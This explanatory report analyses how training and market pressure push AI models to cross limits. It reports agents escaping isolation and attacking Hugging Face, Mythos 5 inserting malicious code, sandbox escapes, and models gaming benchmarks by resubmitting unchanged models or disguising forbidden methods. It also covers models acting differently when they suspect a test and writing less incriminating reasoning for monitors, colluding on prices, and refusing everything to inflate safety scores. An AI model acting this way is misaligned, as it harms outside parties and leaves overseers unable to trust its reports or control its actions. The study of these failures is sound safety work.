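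The conclusion changes if optimising costs the company more than 6 in returned products, cancelled contracts or fines, because holding back is then more profitable even if the rival optimises. Much of the disagreement about competition is therefore about how large these costs are and whether the company responsible bears them.

A voluntary agreement to hold back would have its own weakness, because each side could gain by breaking it. Price agreements between the models in Vending-Bench failed for this reason. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Those agreements would have harmed customers, so their collapse was welcome, but AI companies that agreed to avoid manipulative design would face the same temptation. Their agreement would need a way to detect and punish breaches.

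### Whether customers reward restraint

Business customers have good reason to avoid an unreliable model because they have to repair the broken code they pay for, and they can compare suppliers on their own work. Anthropic has grown very quickly by selling mainly to such customers, and according to its filing, 11,900 of them each spend more than $100,000. This suggests that an AI company can keep up without selling ads, but customers may have chosen Anthropic for its coding models rather than its restraint.

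The evidence on reputation is weaker. Battelle notes in *Will Anthropic Pivot to Consumer?* (2026) that Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in March 2026, during a dispute in which the US government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Some people may have downloaded it to support the company's stand, while others may only have heard of it through the news. Downloads are also weak evidence of whether people kept using the app.

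Concern for reputation probably works best against harms that customers can recognise. An invented product feature or a failed program can lose a company its next sale. Flattery may instead bring customers back, since it made people in the experiments described earlier more inclined to return. The competitive argument is therefore stronger for consumer chatbots than for tools whose results a business can check. It is strongest where the harm falls on someone other than the customer, as with disinformation that helps a candidate win.

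### Making misconduct cost more

Rules can close the gap between what a company gains and what others lose, and some already exist. El and Zou argue that US consumer protection law could cover the invented silicone claim. A fine changes a company's choice only if it is large and likely enough. In the example above, a fine of 20 with a one-in-four chance of detection has an expected cost of 5, which is less than the gain of 6.

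Restraint by a single supplier has limits. El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election material, but OpenAI's system rejected the job. It had no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement. Their main experiments used open models, which anyone can train for any of these purposes.

A company that tells a model to earn money can also state what the model must not do, require human approval for unusual decisions and count violations against its score. Andon Labs already describes how models behave as well as publishing their balances, so a buyer can reject a high-earning model that lies to suppliers. However, El and Zou acknowledge that individual checks cannot cover every kind of misbehaviour.

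## Safety limits and safety tests under pressure to score

Some safety limits forbid actions that would help a model finish its task. An agent may have instructions to stay inside a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment, when the information it needs is outside. If training scores only whether the task succeeded, it favours crossing the limit for the same reason it favours editing a test. Developers use safety tests to check whether limits hold, but a safety score is also a proxy, and a model can raise it without becoming safer.

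### Why a limit gives way

Suppose a model succeeds at a hard task in 30 per cent of attempts if it respects a limit and in 50 per cent if it crosses it. With 1 point for a success and 0 for a failure, the average rewards are

respecting the limit: 0.30 × 1 = 0.30

crossing the limit: 0.50 × 1 = 0.50

Once the model has tried crossing the limit, training will make it more common. An instruction in the prompt does not change this calculation, because it does not affect the score. A penalty does. If the developer subtracts a penalty each time a monitor detects a crossing, crossing earns on average

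0.50 − detection rate × penalty

The model then scores higher by respecting the limit only if the detection rate times the penalty exceeds 0.20. The table shows how large the penalty must be for this task and for a task that the model can complete only by crossing the limit.

| Share of crossings detected | Penalty must exceed, 30% succeed honestly | Penalty must exceed, no honest solution |
|---|---|---|
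| 100% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 |
| 1% | 20 | 50 |

As with cheating on tests, the pressure is greatest on impossible tasks. A larger penalty cannot always make up for a poor monitor. If a monitor detects 3 per cent of crossings but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 20 before an honest attempt scores higher than a crossing. With a penalty of 20, an honest attempt at the first task averages 0.30 − 0.02 × 20, or −0.10, so the model would score higher by refusing the task, which scores 0. Penalising a model for what a monitor detects can also teach it to hide the behaviour.

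Developers can also reward the model for stopping. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes making ordinary training tasks impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had begun communicating with one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, and agents broke into its systems.

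The agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They believed the grader would check how they reached an answer as well as whether it was right. METR understands that OpenAI had not built this check, so a mistaken belief about the grader contributed to an attack on another company. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Their behaviour looks more like reward-seeking than a fixed habit of cheating.

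The expected-reward calculation explains only part of what happened. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. A model trained only to raise its own score would have no obvious reason to do this, so habits of teamwork learned elsewhere may have contributed.

METR's totals are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. In August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

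### Models that explained away the evidence

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which its models gained access to outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had to find information hidden in a fictional company's system. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the internet was simulated, as they had repeatedly stated in their reasoning, but it later judged this explanation too generous. Researchers replayed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that were shown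 the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most replays.

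The AI Security Institute had a similar incident in the same month. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a simple mistake about what was real cannot explain all of its behaviour. Other companies' models gave similar results, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

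### Whether training rewards caused the incidents

The best evidence that rewards contributed comes from a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more prone to reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, it carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking learned in flawed training tasks is also the main reason some models try to leave their sandboxes more often than others.

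Mild cases of biased reasoning, by contrast, fell from 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0 per cent near the end. If training had consistently rewarded such reasoning, it should have become more common. In the most common kind of mild case, the model recognised that it was breaking a rule but reasoned that the tests would not check for this. Anthropic found no single cause for the more severe biased reasoning in the incident. Training for success may make a model more willing to cross limits without producing every justification it gives for doing so.

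### Safety tests as proxies

Anthropic's tests before release gave little warning of these problems. Its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. After the incidents, Anthropic tested its models in a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and in coding tasks they could not finish without probing the sandbox. Severely harmful actions in the hacking exercise included deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system.

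| Model | Severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was much worse than Opus 4.8 on both, so the earlier tests had missed a large difference. The results for Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on the test. It never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks, but it acted harmfully in a third of the hacking runs. In separate testing, an outside partner saw it use a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Anthropic cautions that its simulated exercises are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

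A safety score can also rise simply because models become more capable. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general ability, and found a strong correlation for many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. A more capable model may really make fewer harmful mistakes, so a benchmark that correlates with ability can still be useful, but it is little help in judging whether the developer's safety work had any effect.

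If a score counts only refusals of harmful requests, a model can get full marks by refusing everything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful. One model refuses 90 harmful requests and 9 harmless ones, while another refuses 99 harmful and 180 harmless ones. The second model scores higher, 99 per cent against 90, but refuses 20 times as many harmless requests. Measuring refusals of harmless requests as well removes this advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures both, and reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing harmless ones less often.

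The choice of questions can also favour a newer model. OpenAI built some of its tests from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. If two models each fail one request in ten, and their failures are unrelated, the older model will score 0 per cent on a test made only of its own failures and the newer one about 90 per cent, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges that it expects the older models to score low for this reason. A fairer comparison would use requests chosen without reference to either model's mistakes.

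### When a model suspects a test

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests could appear harmless during testing and behave differently after release.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic used a stricter definition, which required signs in the model's internal activations that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this definition, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models.

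cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, including whether it makes the behaviour better or worse. Either is possible. A model that suspects a test of its honesty may be more honest than usual. But in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, every run with a severely harmful action involved a model that thought the situation was at least partly fake. Recognising a simulation may therefore have made the results worse than they would be in a real system.

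This uncertainty also affects claims of progress. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training improved or because they recognised the evaluation. Researchers can investigate this by altering a model's internal activations, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but Apollo Research notes that outside evaluators need deeper access to models to do so. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's output expresses a belief that the situation is simulated, because the reasons for that belief may be invalid.

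### Claude's attempts to raise safety scores

Safety benchmarks are most clearly proxies when an AI model optimises against them directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. For each failure, five Claude agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, training a model for about 30 minutes per attempt and receiving its scores on three to five public benchmarks.

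Claude improved the scores for all ten failures. In the main runs, the best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

Several precautions made these scores harder to game. The researchers combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored 0, where an ordinary average would give 60. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one more benchmark from Claude for each failure. The top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. By contrast, when Claude optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

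A monitor found attempts by Claude to cheat in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, Claude resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score through random variation, which inflates a result in the same way as publishing the best score from 27 identical versions. Other attempts copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden method. Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its task, and none became a reported result. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that the agents were best at justifying.

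In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created safety training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This kind of training may need far fewer resources than developers assumed, or the audit may measure only part of what the full training achieves. Chen and colleagues note that the audit covers only the ten failures they studied, and that they did not test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls such audits only proxies for real-world misalignment.

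Bowkis and colleagues worry more about safety research that no benchmark can check (*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, 2026). They argue that optimisation pressure removes the mistakes human reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. Combining many results with these hidden mistakes could then produce an overconfident safety assessment. Chen and colleagues accept this concern for tasks that are hard to supervise, and chose to study failures that already had benchmarks partly to avoid it.

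### Evidence that models respect limits more often

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely than its predecessors to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

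Such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the newer model also suspects tests more often. Two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained from the same halfway point allow a better comparison. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe, biased reasoning averaged 4.1 in the released version and 2.8 in the other, which practised on a wider range of tasks teaching it to respect limits. Training therefore probably accounts for at least part of the improvement.

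OpenAI reports similar progress. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for higher-severity misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol tried to exploit it in 55.4 per cent of attempts, while Astra never tried.

Critics note that the improvement was greatest on tests that resembled the Hugging Face incident. In more realistic work settings, misbehaviour fell by a factor of two or three, and the coding simulation produced about as many lower-severity flags as before. Training may therefore have corrected specific failures without removing a more general tendency to misbehave. Astra also reasoned about how it would be graded in about half of its attempts at the shortcut test. OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information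 in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning might find fewer problems even if behaviour had not changed.

Outside tests suggest a real but incomplete improvement. Apollo Research caught Astra falsifying data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs of a simulated research task, compared with 0.36 per cent for Sol. The AI Security Institute found that Astra took malicious actions in up to 12 per cent of simulated runs in which its instructions were unclear about whether it could use the internet. Halving failures across several unrelated tests is better evidence of general progress than eliminating them on one test that resembles a known failure. In September, OpenAI added a note to its results saying that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

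### Release decisions under pressure

When a company decides what to release, it weighs safety results against usability, deadlines and rivals' progress. For Mythos 5, Anthropic chose between two candidates. The first had trained on early versions of the tasks that reward stopping at a limit. The second had not, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second candidate, which employees had found much more usable.

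Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. Its staff had clear evidence that people liked the model and only weak evidence of a problem, as OpenAI did when it decided to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A small difference on a noisy safety test can reflect a much larger difference in situations the test does not cover, but it is easy to dismiss.

Poor safety results can also stop a release. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

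A test that can block a release also becomes a target for developers. Suppose a model with a serious flaw has a 10 per cent chance of passing. If the developer revises and retests it five times without fixing the flaw, the chance that at least one version passes is about 41 per cent. As with benchmarks, a separate final test reduces this risk. OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. This is some independent evidence that OpenAI had improved the model's behaviour and not just its results on internal tests.

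On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and it has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

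The delay gives Anthropic's researchers more time, but its wider effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic also supports coordinated and verifiable pacing of development across the industry. If rivals had to wait as well, a company would lose less by delaying a model that did badly on a safety test.
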